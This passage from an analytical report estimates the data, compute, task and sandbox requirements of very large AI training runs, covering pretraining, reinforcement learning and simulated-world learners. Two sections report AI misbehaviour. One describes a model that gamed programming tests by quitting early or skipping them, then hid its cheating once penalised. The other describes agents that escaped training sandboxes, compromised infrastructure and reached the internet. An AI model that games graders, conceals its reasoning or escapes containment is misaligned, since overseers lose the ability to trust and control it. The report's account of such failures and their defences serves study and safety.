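Whether that works depends on the size of the model, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found by training hundreds of models on up to 16 passes. A large model can memorise a small dataset, and its predictions of new text then get worse. In its simplest form, their formula adds a penalty to Hoffmann's:

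penalty = P × R × N / U

Here R is the number of extra passes, U is the amount of distinct text and P is a measured constant. D still counts every token the model reads, so repeating text both helps and hurts. In the full version, the harm grows faster than linearly with the number of passes.

This changes how a developer should use spare computation. With 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a developer who ignored the penalty would train a model of 700 million parameters for ten passes, whereas Lovelace and colleagues' formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When they trained both, the smaller model was on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20.4 equally likely ones, compared with 17.7 for the larger model.

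The penalty should be milder in the reference run because a model with 29 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of text has only 0.3 parameters per distinct token, while their winning model had more than four. However, their largest dataset held 6 billion tokens, and nobody has published a test of six passes over anything close to 100 trillion tokens.

Developers can also repeat some texts more than others. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that developers can usefully repeat scarce text, such as text in a small language, far more times when they mix it with general text. The best mathematics or legal writing could therefore appear many times in a training run that includes ordinary web pages only once or twice.

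### Learning more from each token

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. Under the usual recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Two changes fixed this. The first was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. The second was to average the predictions of several separately trained models, known as an ensemble. The researchers estimated that the two changes together could match the usual recipe's results with about a fifth of the text.

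*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) turns these methods into a plan for a limited budget. On 100 million tokens, older recipes reached their lowest error at around 10^19 FLOP and then got worse with more compute. The paper's recipe had a lower error at that budget and was still improving at 10^20 FLOP.

These gains probably overstate what the reference run could get. By the rule of 20, a single pass over 100 trillion tokens takes a model of 5 trillion parameters and 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the reference budget is 33 times that. Baron and colleagues compared recipes on 100 million tokens, for which a single pass takes 3 × 10^15 FLOP, at budgets 3,000 to 30,000 times larger. Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving is an estimate for unlimited compute. At 33 times, the simple approach of training a larger model for a few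 passes still works, and a developer would gain only part of the benefit of the newer methods.

### Text written by models

A developer can have an existing model write the missing 280 trillion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters would need 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to do this, less than a ten-thousandth of the reference budget. It is unclear how much a new model would learn from this text.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on web text, model-rephrased web text, model-written textbooks, and mixtures of these. At the larger data budgets, a model trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same error as a model trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and the textbooks alone were clearly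 worse. A more capable generator didn't necessarily produce better training text than one with 8 billion parameters.

At that share, the reference run would need about 385 trillion tokens of human text, close to the estimated stock, instead of 580 trillion. But the largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters, about a ten-thousandth of the size needed here. The evidence conflicts on how the best share changes with size. Kang and colleagues found that larger models benefited less from synthetic text. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share rose from about 12.5% at 3 billion parameters to 25% at 6 billion. The two projects made their synthetic text in different ways, which may explain the difference.

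Some researchers worry about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues looked at one generation of such training and saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but some with the textbooks. Rephrasing can make a fact easier to learn, but it can't supply facts that neither the original page nor the generator contains. Mathematics and programming are more promising, because a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

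### Pictures, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens of text and its video to 1,350 trillion, at 30 tokens for an image or a second of video. Much of this would presumably fail any quality filter, and a second of video may teach a language model much less than 30 tokens of prose. They concluded that images and video wouldn't prevent a shortage of training data. The amount of text in training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate even a stock five times larger would last less than two years longer. Some evidence suggests that training on images and text together improves performance on both, though it comes from much smaller models.

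Social media and messaging services each hold around a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't index. Using private messages would be a serious breach of privacy, and the text is split among rival companies. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

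### Using a larger model instead

The cheapest remedy is to accept 300 trillion tokens and spend the rest of the computation on size, which gives a model of 56 trillion parameters. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues shows how little this costs:

| Training tokens | Parameters | Error above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 580 trillion | 29 trillion | 0.0183 |
| 300 trillion | 56 trillion | 0.0186 |
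| 100 trillion | 167 trillion | 0.0212 |

The developer could make up for the difference between the first two rows with about 7% more computation. If only 100 trillion tokens were available, it would need 2.3 times more. This approach eventually stops working, because a model can't learn what isn't in its text. In a similar calculation, Villalobos and colleagues found that the approach can match the gains from up to a hundredfold increase in computation before progress levels off. By the rule of 20, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, and the reference run is only about four times larger.

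These estimates extrapolate Hoffmann's formula far beyond the models it was fitted to. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested 20 combinations of model size and dataset and found that the formula fits badly when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. The shortage of text could do several times as much harm as the table suggests and the run would still be worth doing, but the same would not be true of a run of 10^31 FLOP.

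### What a lower error is worth

By the same fit, a well-designed model trained with 10^27 FLOP ends with an error 0.042 above the floor of 1.82, and one trained with 10^29 FLOP ends 0.018 above it. The extra compute removes more than half of the remaining error above the floor but lowers the total error by only about 1%.

That difference of 0.023 may still matter. By the formula, Gopher and Chinchilla differ by 0.026, and Chinchilla scored almost eight percentage points higher on MMLU. But nobody knows whether the next 0.023 would come from better reasoning or from better prediction of rare names and dates. The floor is also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues originally estimated it at 1.69, which differs from the later estimate by more than five times the whole improvement.

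Lower error doesn't guarantee improvement at every task. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. In one of Lovelace and colleagues' comparisons, the model that was better at predicting general text was slightly worse on a set of 19 language tasks. A developer who needs a particular skill has to measure that skill in models of several sizes, and some skills are too weak in small models to measure.

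### Serving a very large model

A model with 29 trillion parameters needs 5.8 × 10^13 FLOP for every token it reads or writes. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed could process about seven tokens a second, which at $2 an hour for the chip costs about $80 per million tokens before any profit. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, OpenAI charged $75 per million tokens that GPT-4.5 read and $150 per million that it wrote. Those were 15 and 10 times the GPT-4o prices listed on the page.

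Serving a model can quickly take more compute than training it. This happens once customers have used three times as many tokens as the model trained on, a threshold of 1,700 trillion tokens here. Google said in 2025 that it was processing 980 trillion tokens a month across its products. At that rate, the model would reach the threshold in under two months.

Size also makes a model slow. At one byte per parameter, this one takes up 29 terabytes and needs about 45 servers with eight H100s each to hold it in memory. If each server holds some of the layers, every new token must pass through all 45 in turn, and each server takes at least 24 milliseconds to read its parameters from memory. One token would take over a second, and a 500-word answer more than ten minutes. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 chips with more memory, so three racks could hold the model and produce a token in under a tenth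 of a second. A dense model of 56 trillion parameters would need roughly twice the memory and take twice as long per token.

One way around this is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single one an eighth of the size and kept 83% of the improvement. If that holds at scale, a developer could train a huge model, use it mainly to train smaller ones, and sell access to those. The developer would then have to recover the cost of the reference run through models that competitors might match with cheaper methods.

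### One attempt

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers can usually afford to train their largest models only once. If the run becomes unstable, the developer can return to a saved copy and continue. An error in the data or the basic settings is worse, because it may not show until most of the money has been spent. The reference run would cost around $35 billion at the prices likely in 2029.

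Developers therefore choose their settings on small models and extrapolate, but the published rules for extrapolating conflict. For weight decay, Baron and colleagues list three rules, which lower the setting in proportion to the amount of text, to the square root of text times parameters, or to the width of the network. Yet experiments with repeated text show that larger models need more weight decay. Baron and colleagues searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of passes over it, and found that weight decay should rise with model size to the power of 0.40, so a model 100 times larger needs about six times as much.

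Their rule predicted nearly the best settings for a run 16 times larger than any used to fit it, and it beat all the other rules. For the reference run, a test at a sixteenth of the size would use 6 × 10^27 FLOP, several times the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Most tests would have to be thousands of times smaller than the final run, and predictions from even a good rule could be less accurate across that larger gap.

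### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after pretraining it with about ten times the computation used for GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so the company spread the run over several. The run succeeded by the usual standard. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much benchmark scores should rise with more pretraining, and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend.

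GPT-4.5 was still a disappointment. Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July, less than five months after releasing it.

GPT-5 followed in August and outperformed GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks. It probably used less training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), whereas every earlier GPT had used more than the one before. GPT-5 probably needed less because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve a model, by training it on tasks after pretraining. In Epoch AI's round-number illustration, if GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, the new methods could get the same performance from $20 million and $2 million.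 The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training tasks and computation for experiments, and a larger model needs more of all three. Meanwhile, Anthropic was taking customers who wanted help with code. The cost of serving a larger model may also have mattered, though Epoch AI is unsure how much, since OpenAI could have distilled it into a smaller one.

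GPT-4.5 improved about as much as its size predicted, so the case is weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working. It shows more clearly that a predictable improvement can be a poor use of compute when another method needs less. The later training had this advantage only temporarily. It had started from around 1% of the compute, so OpenAI could multiply it many times without adding much to the total. Once it takes up a large share, further growth requires a larger training run, which is why Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

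The estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra supports that prediction. It would be about five times the compute of GPT-4.5, if GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4. There are other signs that models are growing again. Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion. Anthropic mentioned model weights of several terabytes in a risk report published in February 2026.

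OpenAI hasn't said how much of Astra's total training compute went into pretraining, and Epoch AI cautions that it has little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025. Astra could have had a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4.5, or a similar one followed by far more training on tasks.

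## Sizing reinforcement learning on a language model

Reinforcement learning starts with a model that has already learned from text. The model sometimes solves a maths problem or fixes a program, and training makes the steps that led to those successes more likely. Because the model writes its own training material, the supply of human text no longer limits the run. The developer instead needs tasks with reliable scores, and enough time for attempts to finish, since nobody can fully score an attempt before it ends. If each attempt takes a month, a 270-day run has time for only nine rounds, no matter how many chips it uses.

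### One training step

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical step. Their model, which has 8 billion parameters, receives 48 maths problems and attempts each one 16 times, writing up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a score of 1 or 0. The trainer then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the others at the same problem:

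advantage = score − average score of the 16 attempts

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. The update raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers it for every token in the failed ones, in proportion to the advantage. On an easy problem where 15 of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of only 0.06. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

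The score doesn't show which of an attempt's thousands of tokens made it succeed or fail. A successful attempt may include a bad idea that the model later dropped, and the update reinforces that idea too. Training relies on these errors cancelling out over many attempts.

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so generating the attempts accounts for a quarter of the compute if the model learns from all of them. If the attempts at half the problems have zero advantage and the trainer skips them, generation's share rises to 40%.

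Generation takes up even more of the chips' time. During an update, the chips can process all of an attempt's tokens at once, because the text already exists. During generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory for every new token. One read can serve many attempts, but the chips still run far below their peak speed. For example, if they reach 10% of peak when generating and 40% when updating, generation takes 57% of the chip time even if no attempts are wasted. The whole run then needs 75% more chips than a pretraining run with the same number of FLOP. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) treat generation as the main constraint on this kind of training and measure their budgets in attempts.

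### The ceiling on one set of problems

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out whether reinforcement learning scales as predictably as pretraining. They set aside 1,000 problems from a collection of 53,000, trained on the rest in repeated passes, and measured how often the model solved the ones it hadn't seen. A power law fitted the results poorly. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, fitted much better:

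R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, R is the pass rate at that point, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never exceeds. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the team's best recipe. At that steepness, the model has made 90% of its total gain when compute reaches three times C_mid, and 99% at ten times. A developer who keeps training the same model on the same problems therefore soon gets little further improvement.

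The ceiling depends on the recipe. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model give slightly different probabilities for the same token, and some of these rounding errors affect the update as if they were real differences. Larger batches and longer attempts slowed the model's early progress but raised its ceiling. Some recipes that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones. Starting with a better model helped most. A mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

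Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. This is useful, but it is only a twofold extrapolation, while OpenAI predicted GPT-4's error from runs 10,000 times smaller. Even at the chips' full rated speed, 100,000 GPU-hours would be 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the reference budget is more than 100,000 times larger. The problems were nearly all mathematics, with some programming, and the model used no tools. Khatri and colleagues leave agents that act over many steps to future work.

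Cheng and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts:

total attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × updates

The experiments used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. On problems that the model solved in 30% to 60% of its attempts before training, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget up to 512 attempts. Raising the number to 2,048 brought no further gain. On problems that the model had solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best number levelled off sooner, because additional attempts mostly went to problems it still couldn't solve. On the easier set, varying the number of different problems in each update changed the score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for varying the number of attempts per problem.

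More attempts made the model more reliable on the easier problems, which it more often solved four times out of four, and helped it find a rare first success on the hard ones. They also reduced interference, in which learning to solve one problem makes the model worse at another. In a simple mathematical model with a single problem, Cheng and colleagues found that a developer should prefer more updates to more attempts. With thousands of problems, interference reversed that result.

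In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Google DeepMind's Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested prediction over a wider range, but with small game-playing agents instead of language models. The agents played Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a simplified relative of Minecraft. Average scores rose unevenly, so the researchers compared pairs of agents on the same 1,024 levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and used the results to calculate Elo ratings. Ratings rose by about 240 points for every tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and about 220 in Craftax. Lines fitted to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP overestimated the ratings at 10^19 FLOP by about 80 points, an error of 11 percentage points in the chance of winning. Average scores were much harder to extrapolate.

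In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and won again at 10^15. In between, the agents had stopped fighting enemies and learned to enter a dungeon, which earned them more. Replacing one skill with another requires no extra network capacity, so the smaller network could benefit from having practised more for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment. A language model that trains on thousands of kinds of tasks could go through many such changes, and a small test that fell in the middle of one would mislead the developer.

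### What a pass or fail can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning extracts very little information from its compute. Pretraining gives the model the correct token at every position. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a trained model can already predict most of it, so Ord estimates that each token provides around 3 bits of new information.

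A pass or fail gives at most 1 bit for an entire attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

bits per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward gives an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. DeepSeek's R1 models wrote 12,000 to 23,000 tokens for a competition maths problem, so they received less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 model wrote around a million tokens on software and research tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which would mean less than 1 bit per million tokens.

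A developer could spend the whole reference budget on reinforcement learning with an existing model of 1 trillion active parameters. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the budget would cover 1.25 × 10^16 tokens, or 12.5 billion attempts of a million tokens each. The scores would contain at most one bit per attempt, or about 1.6 gigabytes in total. By Ord's figure, 300 trillion tokens of text provide about 70,000 times as much information.

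Ord warns against reading too much into such ratios. They compare the most a model could learn, which may be far more than it does learn. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program works is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment. And a model that has learned from text may mostly need to choose among things it can already do, which takes few bits, since 30 are enough to single out one strategy among a billion.

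He suspects that the drawback is narrowness, as it was with DeepMind's early game players. If he is right, a language model trained mainly on tasks will excel at those tasks and improve much less at everything else. The scaling studies provide little evidence either way. Khatri and colleagues' model got better at a separate maths competition, but that is close to what it was trained on. One of Cheng and colleagues' models, trained only on very hard problems, became much worse at easy ones, although mixing in some easy problems largely prevented that.

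Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* makes a second argument from the charts OpenAI published with its o1 and o3 models. Letting o1 think 100 times as long raised its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training. In general, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning seemed to help about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

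That was still worthwhile while reinforcement learning used a tiny share of the training compute. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord expected perhaps one or two more such increases before the cost became prohibitive.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its original chart, and Ord read the slopes from only a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it cost so little, and better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, DeepSeek's method, though at far smaller budgets than o1's. Epoch AI agrees that the gains come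 largely from longer thinking, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year.

Even on Ord's figures, the reference run would bring a substantial gain. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning, the run's 10^29 FLOP would be 400 times as much. By Ord's rule, the gain is the square root of that, so the new model could match the old one with a twentieth of the thinking. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on running its models would save a great deal. But the rule comes from one maths competition and a few other tests, and Khatri and colleagues' ceilings suggest that the developer would need a steady supply of new tasks to get this far.

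### Nine rounds of month-long attempts

Suppose the trillion-parameter model generates 50 tokens a second and each round of attempts has to finish before the next begins. The table excludes the time for scoring and updating.

| Length of one attempt | Rounds in 270 days | Tokens per attempt | Total attempts on 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 810 | 1.4 million | 8.7 billion |
| 1 week | 38 | 30 million | 410 million |
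| 1 month | 9 | 130 million | 96 million |

In every row, about 11 million attempts run side by side. The budget is enough to generate that many streams of text for 270 days, and the length of the task affects only how often the model can be updated. Khatri and colleagues updated their model 7,400 times in their longest run. Fitting that many updates into 270 days would limit each attempt to 53 minutes.

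The hours in the table are how long the model takes to do a task. A model may finish a person's week of work in an afternoon, which would move the task up the table. But Ord guesses that o3 uses a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour and a half, and at this speed those tokens would take five and a half hours. Faster chips shorten the time the model spends writing, but not the time it waits for a laboratory experiment to finish or a customer to reply.

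Parallel attempts make each round more informative by averaging out luck, covering more tasks and turning up successes too rare to appear in a small sample. However, none of the 11 million month-long attempts in the first round can use what the others discover. A skill that builds on an earlier one has to wait for the next round, and there are only nine rounds. Cheng and colleagues concluded that parallel and sequential compute are "not interchangeable". Their largest updates used 65,536 attempts, about a 160th of what one round would contain here. At 512 attempts per task, a round would cover about 21,000 tasks. Whether an update can make good use of that much data depends on the critical batch size, which nobody has published for tasks of this length.

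Partial scores let the trainer update the model before an attempt ends. If a grader can count how many tests a half-finished program passes, for example, the first update can come after one day of a month-long attempt. Partial scores also distinguish between attempts that all fail in the end, which a pass-or-fail grade can't do. In principle, a detailed score could carry 32 bits of information instead of one, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

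The accuracy of a partial score depends on how well the developer can judge progress. A program's design can score well in the first week by passing every test, yet make the fourth week's work impossible. The developer can save half-finished projects and start new attempts from them, so the model can practice the later stages without repeating the earlier ones. But the developer still can't tell whether a project's first week went well until the project is finished. The limit matters much less if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, because a few rounds of long attempts might then be enough.

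### Slow attempts and stale ones

With 11 million attempts in progress, a few will always take far longer than average. If the trainer waits for all of them, the slowest attempt sets the length of the round, and most of the chips sit idle towards the end. Tasks that usually take eight hours but sometimes take 24 would allow 270 rounds instead of 810.

A time limit solves the idling but affects what the model learns. Khatri and colleagues cut off long attempts by inserting a message that time is up and the model should answer. This works for a maths problem, but an agent halfway through repairing a large program may have nothing to submit. If every slow attempt counts as a failure, the model learns to hurry or to prefer solutions it can finish quickly.

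In PipelineRL, the method that Khatri and colleagues adopted, some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model. After each update, the generating chips load the new parameters and continue their unfinished attempts. The model eventually reached a similar ceiling as with the usual method, but it used less compute because the chips spent less time idle.

The trainer then learns from stale attempts, which older versions of the model wrote at least in part. To correct for this, it compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability at the time of writing, and weights the token by the ratio:

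weight = min(current probability / original probability, cap)

The cap prevents a few tokens with extreme ratios from dominating the update. This correction works only while the two versions of the model are similar. Khatri and colleagues got the best results by letting the trainer run at most eight updates ahead.

If that limit also held for long tasks, a run could make about 6,500 updates with eight-hour attempts, 300 with week-long ones and 72 with month-long ones. The developer could instead split each round's 11 million attempts into 160 updates of the size that Cheng and colleagues used, but the last update would train the model on attempts made 160 updates earlier. Neither method has public results for attempts lasting days. The extra updates make better use of each attempt, but the developer would still have to wait a month for the result of a month-long attempt.

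### Finding enough tasks

In early 2025, Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *Questions about the Future of AI* that he kept hearing that a shortage of environments was holding back reinforcement learning, and asked why they were so hard to build. For a programming task, a developer has to supply a working copy of the software and everything it depends on, a clear request, and tests that accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one. The task also can't be too easy or too hard for the model.

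How many tasks the reference run needs depends mostly on how many attempts the model makes at each. Suppose the run makes 8.7 billion eight-hour attempts, returns to every task ten times, and pays $1,000 to have each task written and checked. (The price is an assumption for the sake of the sum.)

| Attempts per visit to a task | Different tasks needed | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 million | $54 billion |
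| 512 | 1.7 million | $1.7 billion |

The tasks would cost more than the $35 billion estimated for the computation with 16 attempts per visit, but only about a twentieth of that $35 billion with 512. Cheng and colleagues' result would therefore save the developer money if it holds for agents as well as for maths problems. But in their experiments, the model began to overfit with 512 attempts per problem when the collection had only 500 problems.

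Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem the model solved in at least 90% of its attempts, and this raised the ceiling on performance. Replacing the easy tasks gets more expensive because harder ones take experts longer to write and even longer to check.

Software can generate some training tasks automatically. A program can take a bug that someone has repaired in a public project, undo the repair, ask the model to fix the bug and run the project's tests. This gives a large supply of tasks at little cost, but the tests may miss mistakes, and the model may remember the repair from its pretraining. Few other kinds of work leave such records. Legal arguments and business plans have no test suite, so the developer must pay people to judge them or train another model to do so.

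### Graders that the model can fool

Language models exploit faulty scores much as the CoastRunners agent did. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that, during training on programming tasks, learned to make programs quit before the tests could fail, or to have the tests skipped. The team noticed because the model had written down its plans while thinking. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it often kept cheating without mentioning it.

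Rare grader faults matter most on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts and fools the grader once in 1,000. Ten out of every 11 passes are then false, so training mostly teaches the model to cheat. Making more attempts helps the model find rare solutions, but it also helps it find rare faults. With 512 attempts, the model has a 40% chance of fooling this grader at least once, and the update then reinforces the behavior that fooled it.

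A developer can keep the tests where the agent can't access them, hide some of them and check a sample of passing solutions by hand. A second, stricter grader that isn't used in training can reveal faults these precautions miss. Each measure makes a task more expensive. A grader that rejects unusual but correct solutions also does harm, because it trains the model to avoid them.

### Sandboxes and the pauses of 2026

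An agent that runs programs needs a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment where its mistakes can't damage anything else. With 11 million attempts in progress at once, the reference run needs 11 million sandboxes. At the generating speed assumed earlier, the run would use about 19 million H100 chips, whose servers would have around 25 ordinary processor cores for each sandbox. That is plenty for most programming, but for tasks such as training a neural network, the agent also needs its own chips. Even one per attempt would add 11 million chips, more than half the number the run already uses.

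Agents can also escape their training sandboxes, which repeatedly interrupted training at OpenAI in 2026. On 20 July the company shut down the service that ran the sandboxes after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some of the training later resumed.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that other research and smaller training runs continued.

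The next pause began around 20 September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most advanced models resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had barred internet access before restarting. Agents trained without internet access can't practise on live websites, so the developer has to build copies of the sites or leave those tasks out.

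Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed the start of a pretraining run from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay will presumably also postpone the reinforcement learning that follows.

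Two pauses as long as OpenAI's in August and September would take 25 days out of a 270-day run. With eight-hour attempts, the run would lose 75 of its 810 rounds. With month-long attempts, it would lose at least one of its nine rounds, and more if the sandboxes had to be shut down before the agents' unfinished work could be saved. A $35 billion run costs about $130 million a day, so 25 idle days would cost $3.2 billion unless the developer used the chips for something else.

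## Sizing a general learner in simulated worlds

A general learner has to learn from its own experience, without the text that gives a language model most of its abilities. Experience accumulates slowly in the real world, so some developers plan to train such a learner in simulations. On plausible assumptions, the reference budget of 10^29 FLOP would be enough to generate 6.6 million years of simulated video. Nobody has shown that this would teach the learner a broad range of skills that work outside the simulator. Richard Sutton, one of the best-known advocates of learning from experience, thinks no simulator will ever be good enough.

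### What sets a general learner apart

Language models, game-playing agents and general learners could all build a shelter in Minecraft, but they would learn how in different ways. A language model learns from players' guides, and with the right tools it can look at screenshots and press keys. An agent that plays many games learns by practising Minecraft or copying people who play it. A general learner would find out what wood is for by hitting a tree and seeing what happens.

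The difference matters most when a task is new to everyone. A language model has to reason from whatever related text exists, and a game-playing agent usually needs another round of training. A general learner should be able to learn the task by trying it, because it has practised learning unfamiliar tasks. Some of the systems that DeepMind calls generalist agents aren't general learners in this sense, because they learned mostly from examples provided by people or other programs.

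### Gato, XLand and the Adaptive Agent

One of these is Gato, which DeepMind described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Its developers turned words, image patches, button presses and the joint angles of a robot arm into tokens, and trained one network of 1.2 billion parameters to predict the next token. With the same parameters, Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real arm. On more than 450 of 604 tasks, it reached at least half the score of the experts it had copied. Most of those experts were agents that DeepMind had trained on one task each, so Gato showed that one small network can hold hundreds of skills, but not how to acquire them in the first place. The training took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the reference budget.

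DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that come closer to a general learner. They trained in XLand, a simulated playground where a program generates the terrain, objects and goals, such as putting a cube near a pyramid or keeping an opponent in sight. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, with no human examples. The training software kept tasks at which an agent sometimes succeeded and discarded those that were too easy or too hard. During training, the agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They then earned at least some reward in nearly every test game that a person could play, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

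*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced a successor, the Adaptive Agent, which gets several attempts at the same unfamiliar task and remembers the earlier ones. A task may have hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. Training rewards the agent for all its attempts together, so it does better if it experiments first and uses what it discovers later. It adapts using this memory, without any change to its parameters. On new tasks the agent improved within minutes, about as fast as people did. Larger networks, longer memories and a wider range of training tasks all helped.

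That is the best published evidence that practice at learning can make an agent a better learner. However, all the tasks took place in rooms with simple shapes, and DeepMind didn't show the agent learning anything as different from those rooms as Minecraft.

### Learning inside a world model

Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a simulator as it goes along. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, their 2025 article in *Nature*, describes the third version, which repeats a cycle:

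1. The agent acts in an environment and stores what happens.
2. A world model learns to compress each observation into a short code, and to predict the next code and the reward from the current code and action.
3. The agent practises on sequences that the world model imagines, each about 15 steps long.
4. It returns to the environment, where its new behaviour produces data that correct the world model.

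Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, though the researchers trained a separate agent for each. It was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, but the researchers rewarded it for each of 12 milestones on the way, such as making a pickaxe.

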